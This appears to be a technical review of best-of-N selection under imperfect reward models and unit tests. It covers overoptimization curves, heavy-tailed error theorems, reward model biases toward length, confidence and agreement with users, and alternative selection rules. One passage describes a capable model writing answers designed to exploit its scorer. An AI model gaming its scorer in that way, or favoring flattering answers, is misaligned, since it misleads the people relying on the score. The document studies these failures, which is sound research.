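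The weaker a model was, the more often its passing programs failed the hidden tests. Several weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many programs they wrote, because too many of their passing programs were wrong. The effect came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests. Incorrect programs that passed also had worse style. For example, they followed naming rules less closely.

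Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that pass the tests despite being wrong. This may be true, but the formula predicts the same pattern without that assumption. Even if wrong programs passed at the same rate for every model, weaker models would write fewer correct ones, so a larger share of their passing programs would be wrong.

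Accuracy levels off in this setup as attempts increase, but the value to the user can still fall. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a benefit of 1 to each correct program, a fixed penalty to each incorrect program that passed the checker, and a value of zero to each task with no passing program. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computation was free. When the penalty exceeded the benefit, the best number was sometimes zero.

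This happens because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose half the problems are easy, and a model solves them on 50% of attempts, and half are hard, and it solves them on 1% of attempts. Suppose also that 8.27% of wrong programs pass the tests, and that a correct program scores 1 and an incorrect one scores −1. About 92% of passing programs for easy problems are then correct, compared with 11% for hard ones. The first few attempts mostly produce passing programs for easy problems, while later attempts mostly add passing programs for hard problems, which are usually wrong. The average score per problem is 0.19 with one attempt, peaks at 0.28 with three, and falls to 0.03 with unlimited attempts.

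### Better tests raise the ceiling

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports the 8.27% used in this example, which is the mean share of wrong programs that passed the original tests on 300 programming problems. Adding automatically generated tests cut this mean to 2.11%, and the number of problems on which more than 5% of wrong programs passed fell from 81 to 27. The table applies the formula to both means, assuming all correct programs pass.

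| Base model's accuracy | Ceiling if 8.27% of wrong programs pass | Ceiling if 2.11% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 98% |
| 10% | 57% | 84% |
| 1% | 11% | 32% |

Better tests help most when correct programs are rare, but the wrong programs that still pass also matter most in that case. Even if only 2.11% of wrong programs pass, about two thirds of the passing programs from a model with 1% accuracy would be wrong.

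Extra tests can never let more wrong programs through, but they can reject correct ones. On one problem, the new tests removed 26 incorrect programs and failed three that earlier checks had judged correct. This is usually worthwhile for best-of-N, because rejecting a correct program only means that more draws are needed.

A larger set of tests is not reliably a better one. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025), random subsets of the tests for competitive programming problems caught similar shares of wrong programs. Wrong programs from two small Qwen models tended to fail on many inputs, not just unusual ones, so almost any test was about as useful as another. *ACES* (2026) describes a different limit for tests written by a language model, which is that some of them are misleading. When every test counted equally in selecting a program, accuracy stopped improving at about 50 to 100 tests.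 Giving more weight to tests that agreed with the others worked better, and 100 weighted tests beat 500 equally weighted ones.

It is less clear whether accuracy declines when a language model judges the answers. Stroebl and colleagues group these judges with unit tests as imperfect checkers, because both can accept a wrong answer. A judge that only accepts or rejects answers has the ceiling given by the formula. A judge that gives detailed grades can also favor particular wrong answers over correct ones, as a reward model can, so accuracy could fall rather than just level off. There is much less evidence on judges at large N than on reward models. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers that their reward models had selected on 128 open-ended questions, but the results were too noisy to distinguish between the methods they compared.

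### Exact checks

With an exact checker, best-of-N succeeds whenever the batch contains a correct answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) call the share of problems for which this happens "coverage". As the number of answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage on 128 MATH problems rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, which is all but two of the problems. Selecting by majority vote or reward model often missed the correct answers in the batch, and the best result from these methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

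Measuring coverage on these math problems requires comparing each answer with a known solution, which an operator would not normally have. Brown and colleagues also tested formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step of a proof without a known solution. Any proof that Lean accepts is valid, so every gain in coverage is a gain in solved problems. The checker may run out of time on a valid proof, but this only means that the model has to write more proofs. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the problem that the user had in mind, and an error there would reintroduce a gap between the score and the true goal.

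For programming, Brown and colleagues count a solution as correct if it passes the tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250. The same tests selected the solutions and judged them, so this experiment could not detect incorrect programs that passed. The 56% is therefore an upper estimate of the share of issues the model really fixed.

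### Where quality peaked

The reward models in these experiments had at most about 8 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show whether a much stronger reward model would have a peak within a practical range of N. The table lists each score, the largest N or number of stored answers per prompt, and the location of any peak.

| Study | Score used for selection | Largest N | Location of the peak |
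|---|---|---|---|
| Aouad and colleagues | Reward models, 0.6B to 4B | 8,192 | Not analyzed; its height rises with training data |
| Khalaf and colleagues | Reward models, 44M | 12,600 stored answers | Within the tested range in some runs |
| Huang and colleagues | OASST, 1.4B | 8,192 | Below 8,192 on GSM8K |
| Huang and colleagues | Reward models, 2B to 8B | 8,192 | None in some cases; accuracy above the base model at 8,192 |
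| Yu and colleagues | OASST, 1.4B | 512 | Below 512 on all three question sets |
| Yano and colleagues | Reward models, 1.7B to 8B | 10,000 stored answers | Varies by problem; some curves have no peak |
| Brown and colleagues | Majority vote or reward model | 10,000 | Little change after about 100 |
| Brown and colleagues | Lean proof checker | 10,000 | None |
| Stroebl and colleagues | Unit tests, with hidden tests as the truth | 200 on HumanEval | Often below 10 if wrong programs carry a cost; otherwise accuracy levels off |

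## Why does true quality fall instead of levelling off?

Quality falls when the highest-scoring answers are worse, on average, than answers with slightly lower scores. Scoring errors unrelated to quality usually just slow the gains. If these errors are heavy-tailed, they can eventually cancel the gains, but selection does worse than a single draw from the base model only when errors favor bad answers.

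Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average true reward of best-of-N as

$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du,$$

where Q(u) is the average true reward of answers at score quantile u, and the other factor is the density ratio from the KL derivation. They prove that V_N changes direction no more often than Q does, so quality can fall with N only if Q falls somewhere. As N grows, V_N approaches the value of Q at the very top of the ranking. At N = 64, 47% of returned answers already come from the top 1% of scores, and at N = 1,000 practically all of them do.

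Writing the proxy reward S as the true reward R plus an error X helps explain why Q starts to fall. We begin with the most harmless kind of error.

### Normal errors only slow the gains

Suppose R and X are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ² and τ², and the errors average zero. Gao and colleagues show that the average true reward of answers with score s is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S = s] = \mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2},$$

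where μ is the base model's average. For normal variables, the best prediction of R from S is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of S. The covariance is σ², because an independent error adds nothing to it. Selection therefore splits between quality and luck in proportion to their variances.

If the scorer's errors have the same variance as true quality, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has an expected score 4.58σ above average, where σ is the standard deviation of true quality. Half of that, 2.29σ, is a gain in true quality, compared with 3.24σ for an exact scorer. If the errors have three times the variance of true quality, the gain drops to 1.62σ. Quality still rises with every increase in N, because higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Gao and colleagues concluded that noise of this kind could not have produced the decline in their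 experiment.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, compares this effect to drafting basketball players by height alone. It suggests that this is the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to overcome, and that Bayes' rule can do so by discounting high scores. In best-of-N, the discount corrects how good the operator expects the chosen answer to be, but it doesn't change which answer is chosen, because reducing every candidate's score by the same proportion leaves the ranking unchanged.

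### What an extreme score reveals

An answer can score very high because it is good or because the error happened to be large and positive. Which explanation is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The table shows how many times more likely a given score is for an answer with true reward 1 than for one with true reward 0, under three kinds of independent error. The Laplace distribution consists of two exponential distributions back to back. Student's t with three degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed.

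| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 33 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 13,400 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | over 10⁴³ | 2.7 | 1.04 |

If errors are normally distributed, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that a score of 10 is strong evidence of a good answer. The same score is only weak evidence if errors follow a Student's t distribution, because the two errors are then almost equally rare.

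Suppose half of a model's answers are right, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. With normal errors, best-of-1,000 picks a right answer about 97% of the time, and accuracy approaches 100% as N grows. With Laplace errors, accuracy levels off at 73%. With Student's t errors, accuracy peaks at about 72% when N is 11, then falls to 66% at N = 100, 58% at 1,000 and 54% at 10,000. It approaches 50% as N grows further.

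Gui, Shao and colleagues proved the general version for bounded true rewards and simulated best-of-N up to N = 512 at six noise levels. Quality declined at every noise level when the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, the tail was so thin that quality was still rising at N = 512, although the theory predicts that quality must eventually return to the base level.

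### The heavy-tail theorems

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove several theorems about what happens when someone optimizes a score with such errors. The one closest to best-of-N concerns keeping only answers whose score is at least t and then raising t, which has much the same effect as raising N. If the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

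$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[R \mid R + X \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[R].$$

In the limit, optimization doesn't improve true reward at all. For this to hold, the error must also be "subexponential", a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, almost always just one of them is huge. Similarly, because huge errors are much more common than huge true rewards, an extreme score almost always comes from an ordinary answer with a huge error. At such extreme scores, the error's tail is also so flat that an extra point or two of true reward barely improves an answer's chance of reaching the threshold t. The answers that pass are therefore a nearly random sample of ordinary ones.

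A companion theorem covers independent errors whose tails are thinner than any exponential. In that case, if true reward has no upper limit, its average among the answers that pass grows without limit as t rises. Normal errors have tails thin enough for this theorem, while Laplace errors have tails too thick for it and too thin for the other.

Kwa and colleagues checked these predictions by simulating best-of-N up to N = 65,536, with 100 trials at each N. The errors had half the standard deviation of true reward, except in one setup where their variance was infinite. With normal errors, true reward rose throughout. In five of the six combinations with lognormal or Student's t errors, true reward rose and then began to fall at N of roughly 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, it peaked at a much larger N. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite average,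 selection never noticeably raised true reward. Even a scorer that is mostly accurate on ordinary answers can therefore become useless at large N.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure is critical. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. Harm here can mean losing earlier gains, so the result is not necessarily worse than no optimization.

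Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some other distribution has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. They construct it by raising the total probability of all outputs scoring above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score, while the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. For example, if scores exceed t with probability 1/t³, giving the outputs that score above one million a total probability of one in 100,000 raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. True reward barely changes, since nearly all outputs are the same as before.

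Best-of-N cannot produce such a distribution, because it makes no output more than N times as likely, and this example multiplies some probabilities by ten trillion. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) bound the growth of best-of-N's proxy reward even with heavy tails. For scores whose tails shrink like exp(−t^θ), the bound grows as (log N)^(1/θ). The theorem is therefore mainly a warning about training methods that rely on a KL limit for safety.

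### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret because they included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but random tokens are a poor substitute for text written by a language model.

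Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also used a search algorithm to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the base model's average, and Llama would almost never write it. A model that returned this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, but its average score would be only about 0.02 points higher. The theorem, by contrast, describes large gains in score at a small KL divergence.

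These results make heavy tails an unlikely explanation for declines at moderate N with these two models. However, the tests measured the tails of the scores, not the errors, although Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores with heavy-tailed errors would be unusual. A sample of 16,000 texts also gives little information about outputs that appear once in a million draws, and the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

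Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that such a gap is unavoidable. If a scorer badly misjudges a fraction p of outputs, the errors change the average true reward of best-of-N by at most Np times the range of true rewards. The errors are therefore hardly detectable until N approaches 1/p, and no finite batch of answers can rule out a decline at larger N.

### Errors tied to low quality

If errors are independent of true reward, they cannot bring average quality below the base level, however heavy-tailed they are. For a given error, a higher true reward gives an answer a higher score, which can only improve its chance of being selected. Better answers are therefore selected at least as often as worse ones.

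Real reward models have failed this way. In tests by Huang and colleagues, selecting with the small OASST reward model lowered accuracy by as much as 20%. Independent errors cannot explain losses that large, so the reward model's errors must have favored wrong answers.

Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that the decline Gao and colleagues found occurred because the reward models' errors depended on quality. Light-tailed errors that were independent of quality would not produce a decline, and the open reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

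True quality can fall even if the scorer doesn't overrate bad answers on average, as long as its errors vary more for bad answers than for good ones. Suppose right answers have a true reward of 1 and wrong answers have a true reward of 0. The scorer's errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0, and their standard deviation is 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones. Wrong answers then score lower on average but receive nearly all of the highest scores. If half of all answers are right, 67% of answers with a score of 2 are right, compared with 14% of those with a score of 4 and 1.5% of those with a score of 5.

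Gui, Shao and colleagues simulated this kind of error with a range of true rewards. In four of the six setups where errors varied more for worse answers, true quality rose and then fell as N increased to 512. In the worst case, it ended below the base level. One failing scorer still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the scorer's errors average zero at every level of true reward. True reward is standard normal, and the scorer is exact except for answers with a true reward between −1 and 1, which get normal errors with a variance of 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from answers in this range. As selection gets stronger, the average true reward tends to 1, not to zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best answers in the range need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Their main point still holds, since normal errors independent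 of true reward would have let it rise without limit.

### Rare outputs that fool the scorer

A scorer can also be accurate on almost all outputs but badly wrong on a few. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a true reward of −2 but gets the highest score. The other outputs have standard normal true rewards, and the scorer ranks them perfectly.

If none of the N draws fools the scorer, which happens with probability 0.999^N, best-of-N returns the best of N ordinary answers. Otherwise it returns an answer worth −2. With m_N for the average of the best of N standard normal draws, the average true reward is

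$$V_N = 0.999^N\, m_N - 2\left(1 - 0.999^N\right).$$

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that a batch contains a fooling output | Average with a perfect scorer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.0% | 1.54 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 9.5% | 2.51 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63.2% | 3.24 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | almost 100% | 3.85 | −2.00 |

True quality peaks at about 2.1 when N is around 80 and falls below the base level when N reaches about 960, while the proxy reward keeps rising. This scorer would be 99.8% accurate on a pairwise benchmark, because only about two random pairs in 1,000 contain exactly one output that fools it.

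The true reward of the fooling outputs determines where the curve ends. If that reward were 1 instead of −2, quality would still rise and fall, but it would level off at 1, well above the base level. How rare these outputs are mainly determines when the decline starts. Making them half as common roughly doubles the N at which quality starts to fall, which adds only about one bit of optimization.

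### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can weaken its relationship to the goal:

- **Regressional:** selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. The example with normal errors is a pure case, and no inexact score can avoid it.
- **Extremal:** selection reaches a region where the relationship that held for ordinary cases breaks down. The proxy may be too simple a model of the goal, or the relationship may change abruptly, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can measure accurately. The outputs that fool the scorer are an abrupt case.
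- **Causal:** someone intervenes and changes the relationship. A teacher who raises recorded grades improves the measure without improving learning.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with different goals exploits the measure, knowing how it will be used.

Independent heavy-tailed errors don't belong clearly to one category in this scheme, because they are plain noise, as in the regressional case, but extreme scores stop being informative, as in the extremal case.

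Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, so best-of-N can produce both. It cannot produce the causal effect as Manheim and Garrabrant define it, because a single round of selection does not change how the model writes or how the scorer works. Gao and colleagues define the causal effect more loosely. In their example, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to reward length, and selection then favors longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this regressional or extremal, since nobody intervened. The difference matters little for measured curves, because Gao and colleagues expect their causal effect to look like the regressional one.

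An adversarial effect would require the base model to write answers designed to exploit the scorer. Gao and colleagues thought their models were not capable enough for this and warned that their scaling laws might break down once models were. Their base models had at most 6 billion parameters, so their judgment does not apply to today's much stronger models. An adversarial model could also produce answers that fool the scorer so often that even a small N would select them.

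### What α and β measure

Gao and colleagues fitted the law R = α√K − βK to the gold reward in their best-of-N results, and they link each coefficient to a different Goodhart effect. The proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to √K, and the gold reward would grow at the same rate if all of that gain were real. They interpret the gap between the proxy's slope and α as the regressional effect. If the proxy's errors were normal and had the same variance as the true reward, α would be half the proxy's slope and β would be close to zero.

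"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes β, the coefficient of the term that lowers true quality, mostly to the extremal effect, in which the reward model fails on answers unlike those in its training data. On this reading, β is smaller for larger reward models because they are more robust to selection.

True quality can fall when a proxy score keeps rising with a feature that has stopped helping. For example, suppose a scorer always gives longer answers higher scores, but length improves quality only up to a point. Let L be an answer's length in standard deviations from the average. If L is normally distributed and the true reward is L − 0.2L², the average true reward rises from −0.2 for a single draw to 1.0 for best-of-10 and 1.2 for best-of-100, then falls to 1.1 for best-of-1,000 and 0.6 for best-of-60,000. The linear term grows roughly as √K and the squared term roughly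 as K, so the curve has about the same shape as the fitted law. Here, β reflects how sharply quality bends downward as answers get longer.

The interpretation of β is plausible, but Gao and colleagues did not test it separately. Independent heavy-tailed errors would also make the gold reward rise and then fall, and over a limited range the fitted β might reflect that decline too. A decline in gold reward would rule out independent errors as the whole explanation only if it went clearly below the base level.

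### Where the decline shows up in real data

Gui, Shao and colleagues looked for the cause of the decline by checking whether the top-scoring answers were worse than average. They used a public collection of answers to five sets of tasks, with 32 answers per prompt from each of four base models. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, which gave 65 combinations of reward model and task set.

In six combinations, all involving writing Python programs, the top eighth of answers by score were worse than the average answer. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. With three others, any selection lowered accuracy. One of these was Nemotron-340B, with a loss of 7.6 points, so even a very large reward model can favor wrong answers.

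The team also varied the scorer's input while keeping the answers fixed. The Tulu-3 8B reward model ranked 256 answers to each of 500 math problems. When it was given both the question and the answer, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6.0 points by N = 256, and the top-ranked 1% of answers were worse than average. The missing question was probably not the whole cause, because replacing it with a placeholder in the usual chat format produced no clear decline. The change of format may have made the reward model's scores less reliable.

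### Features that reward models overvalue

The best-documented errors involve style. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists length, formatting, confident language and agreement with the user among the features that raise reward model scores regardless of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces the bias towards length to the training data, where longer answers are over-represented among those people preferred. A reward model can therefore learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality.

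In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured such biases in five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a leading benchmark. To test for length bias, they compared wrong answers to math questions with short and long versions of correct ones (averaging 171 and 477 words). An older model based on DeBERTa strongly favored length. It did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually picked the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

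Other biases were more consistent. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer stated with doubt. When the correct answer began with an expression of doubt, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues also added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that a reward model had judged correctly without it. The models then favored agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

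For best-of-N, a bias matters only if it changes the ranking of answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues tested this by removing the direction in each reward model's internal activations that represented length, then selecting among 64 answers to grade-school math questions. The average correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.076 to 0.007 in absolute value, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length bias therefore had little effect on accuracy in this test, perhaps because it was already weak. On open-ended prompts, where the bias was slightly stronger, the same correction improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models.

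Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies agreement with the user and expressed confidence as the features most likely to replace length when a developer suppresses length bias. True quality may therefore still fall at large N even if the reward model passes a test for length bias, because flattering or overconfident answers can rank highest.

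## How should N be chosen, and can a different selection rule prevent the decline?

The best N depends on how often the base model writes good answers and how large the scorer's errors are. Several other selection rules can keep quality from collapsing as N grows, but each has its own setting, and choosing it requires information about true reward. In experiments so far, best-of-N with a well-chosen N has usually done about as well as these rules.

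### Balancing search against error

Huang and colleagues compare best-of-N with a target distribution, which can be any better way of answering the prompt. They call the shortfall in average true reward the regret. Their bound on it depends on the target's coverage,

$$C = \sum_y p_{\text{target}}(y)\,\frac{p_{\text{target}}(y)}{p(y)},$$

which is the density ratio between the target and the base model, averaged over the target's answers. Suppose the base model is right 5% of the time and the target returns a random correct answer. Each correct answer is then 20 times as likely under the target, so C = 20. A larger C means that the base model writes the target's answers more rarely.

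The scorer's error, ε, is the root mean square of the difference between proxy and true reward over the base model's answers. If both rewards lie between 0 and R, and N is large enough, then

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N},$$

where the symbol ≲ hides a constant factor.

The search term, which has N in the denominator, reflects the risk of not drawing an answer as good as the target's. The derivation uses a hypothetical program that has access to the target and accepts each draw with a probability proportional to its density ratio, treating ratios above a cap M as M. The program accepts about one draw in M, so M log(R/ε) draws almost always include an accepted one. Since the ratio averages C, at most C/M of the target's probability lies above the cap. Best-of-N picks the highest score from the same batch, so its proxy reward is at least as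 high as the program's. Setting M = N/log(R/ε) and multiplying C/M by R gives the search term.

The error term, ε√N, comes from the density ratios between best-of-N and the base model. Over the base model's answers, these ratios average 1 and never exceed N, so their mean square is at most N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average scoring error among the returned answers is at most ε times the square root of that mean square, and therefore at most ε√N.

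Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

$$N_{\text{best}} = \left(\frac{2\,R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/3}.$$

The table uses R = 1, C = 20 and ε = 0.01, and sets the hidden constant to one. The best N is then about 700.

| N | Search term | Error term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| 300 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 700 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
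| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

An operator cannot use the formula to calculate N for a real system because its true constant is unknown. The formula is more useful for estimating how the best N changes. Ignoring the logarithm, the best N quadruples if the base model covers the target eight times less well, or if the scorer's error falls to an eighth.

The result also depends on how evenly the target raises probabilities. If it makes no answer more than 20 times as likely, as in the example with correct answers, Huang and colleagues prove a better bound, in which the search term shrinks exponentially, as e^(−N/20). With the same ε, the best N falls to about 92 and the sum to 0.11. Such a limit on how much the target raises any answer's probability is usual for questions whose answers are simply right or wrong.

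### One setting with two jobs

Best-of-N has only one setting, so N controls both how widely the program searches and how heavily it relies on the scorer. An operator who generates more candidates also selects more strongly for the scorer's errors.

Huang and colleagues prove that tuning N carefully cannot always remove this loss. For some problems, even at the best N, the regret of best-of-N shrinks only as ε^(2/3), where ε is the scorer's error. The theoretical lower limit on regret for any method that uses sampled answers and their scores is proportional to ε√C. On such problems, reducing the scorer's error a thousandfold would cut the regret of best-of-N about a hundredfold, but could cut the regret of an optimal method a thousandfold.

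### InferenceTimePessimism

The algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, gives the two jobs to separate settings. N controls the search, and a second number, β, controls caution. Each answer gets a weight that depends on its score r and a cutoff λ:

$$w = \max\left(0,\ \frac{r-\lambda}{\beta}\right).$$

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
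2. Find the cutoff λ at which the weights in the batch average one.
3. Go through a batch of answers and accept each with probability w divided by the largest possible weight, (R − λ)/β.
4. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return an ordinary draw from the base model.

In theory the third step uses a fresh batch, but the experiments reused the batch from the first step. If the algorithm accepted no answer, the experiments also returned the highest-scoring one.

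The answers about the blue sky scored 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the long, wrong fifth answer scored 0.8. With β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.5. The wrong answer gets a weight of 3, the highest-scoring correct answer gets 2, and the others get zero. If the base model gave these five answers equally often, the algorithm would aim to return the wrong one 60% of the time and the correct one 40%. Best-of-5 always returns the wrong one when it draws all five.

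The weights grow linearly with the score, whereas those of the exponentially tilted distribution grow exponentially. As a result, no answer can become more than about R/β times as likely, however large N is. For large enough N, Huang and colleagues prove that

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \varepsilon\sqrt{C} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

Increasing β gives up some of the available gain but makes the result less sensitive to scoring errors. At β = ε/√C the three terms are equal, and the bound matches the theoretical limit up to a constant. In the example with C = 20 and ε = 0.01, this β is about 0.002 and the bound is 0.13, compared with 0.40 for best-of-N. Reaching it takes roughly 4,800 draws instead of 700, again assuming the hidden constants are one.

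Huang and colleagues call the algorithm "scaling-monotonic", meaning that its guaranteed level of quality does not fall as N grows. Actual quality can still fall if it starts above that level, but it cannot drop below it.

### How much did it help?

Compared with best-of-N, InferenceTimePessimism helped most with weak reward models. With the small OASST reward model, it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 4.2% on GSM8K and 10.3% on MATH, while best-of-8,192 lowered both. With the much better ArmoRM, it raised accuracy by 53.2% and 91.4%, but best-of-N's gains were more than 10 points larger on both benchmarks.

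The same pattern appears across the 44 combinations of base model, question set and reward model. InferenceTimePessimism was more accurate than Best-of-N in 20 of the 22 combinations with the two smaller reward models, but Best-of-N was more accurate in 14 of the 22 with the two larger ones. Many of the differences were within the margin of error.

This comparison favors the new algorithm, because Huang and colleagues used the best β they found but fixed N at 8,192. They report that best-of-N performs similarly when N is tuned too. They attribute this to the questions all having right or wrong answers, which means the better bound for best-of-N applies. They expect the new algorithm to have a larger advantage on finer judgments, such as whether every step of a proof is correct, but have not tested this.

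### Is best-of-N optimal after all?

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, by Ved Sriraman and Adam Block, reaches a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N. Block also worked on the paper by Huang and colleagues, so this partly revises his own earlier view. Sriraman and Block judge a method by its win rate against a fresh answer from the base model. They measure the scorer's error with the pairwise error δ, which, without ties, is the share of random pairs of answers that the scorer puts in the wrong order.

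The regret, now a shortfall in win rate, satisfies

$$\text{regret} \lesssim N\,\delta\,\log(1/\delta) + E_M, \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\delta)}.$$

Here E_M is the part of the target's probability that cannot be matched when each answer can become at most M times as likely as under the base model. The other term is large when errors are common. Selection makes each answer at most N times as likely as under the base model, so misjudged pairs become at most N times as common.

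In the earlier example of rare outputs that fool the scorer, one output in 1,000 was bad but got the highest score, which gives a pairwise error of about 0.002. At N = 100, the scorer's errors can therefore reduce the win rate by at most 0.2. The actual reduction is about 0.09, because about 9.5% of batches contain one of these outputs.

E_M is at most C/M, so without the logarithms the bound is roughly Nδ + C/N. It is smallest at N = √(C/δ), or N = 100 if C = 20 and δ = 0.002. Sriraman and Block prove that any method that uses only sampled answers and their scores has a regret of about this minimum size on some problem. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is therefore optimal in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor.

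The bound is too loose to be informative for ordinary reward models, though. One scorer in the simulations by Gui, Shao and colleagues misordered 17% of pairs. At that error rate, the bound exceeds 1 by N = 6, but a win rate can never fall short by more than 1. Reward models with pairwise errors of this size can still be useful at much larger N, so their errors must be less harmful than the worst case.

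### Choosing at random from the top

Best-of-N performance still declines if N is too large, even when measured by win rate. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N answers, taking the top N/M by score (rounded up), and returning one of them at random. With M = 100 and N = 10,000, the rule picks from the top 100. If N is no larger than M, only one answer qualifies, and the rule is the same as best-of-N.

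Raising N beyond M helps the program find the top 1/M of the base model's answers, but it doesn't make the selection stricter. The bound on regret becomes E_M + Mδ + 1/N, again up to a constant, which never increases with N.

In the example with fooling outputs, quality under the new rule with M = 100 levels off at about 2.2, because nine in ten of the top 1% of answers are excellent. Under best-of-N, it peaked at about 2.1 and then fell to −2. But if M is too large, quality under the new rule still falls as N grows, until N is well above M. With M = 500, half of the eligible answers are fooling outputs, and quality levels off at about 0.7. With M = 1,000, all of them are, and quality levels off at −2.

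Sriraman and Block ran no experiments, and they expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method where a decline at large N doesn't matter.

### Why the two papers do not contradict each other

The papers measure success by either average reward or win rate, and only average reward depends on how much better one answer is than another. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N can be suboptimal by constructing problems in which rare answers strongly affect average reward but have little effect on win rate.

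The papers also use different measures of the scorer's error, pairwise error and squared error, and one can be small while the other is large. Doubling every score leaves the ranking, and therefore the pairwise error, unchanged, but it can make the squared error large. A scorer can also have a small squared error and still misorder many pairs of nearly equal answers. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small regret in average reward, and that InferenceTimePessimism can be far from optimal for win rate.

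For answers that are either right or wrong, win rate and average reward measure the same thing, and both papers find well-tuned best-of-N close to optimal. For open-ended writing, win rate suits a chat product whose users compare answers, while average reward is better where a single exceptionally good or bad answer has large consequences.

### Soft best-of-N

Another way to limit the scorer's influence is to choose among the N candidates at random, favoring high scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives answer i the probability

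$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j/T}},$$

where r_i is its score and T is a temperature. As T approaches zero, the rule becomes best-of-N. When T is very large, it returns a random candidate, which is the same as an ordinary draw from the base model. Unlike best-of-N, it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

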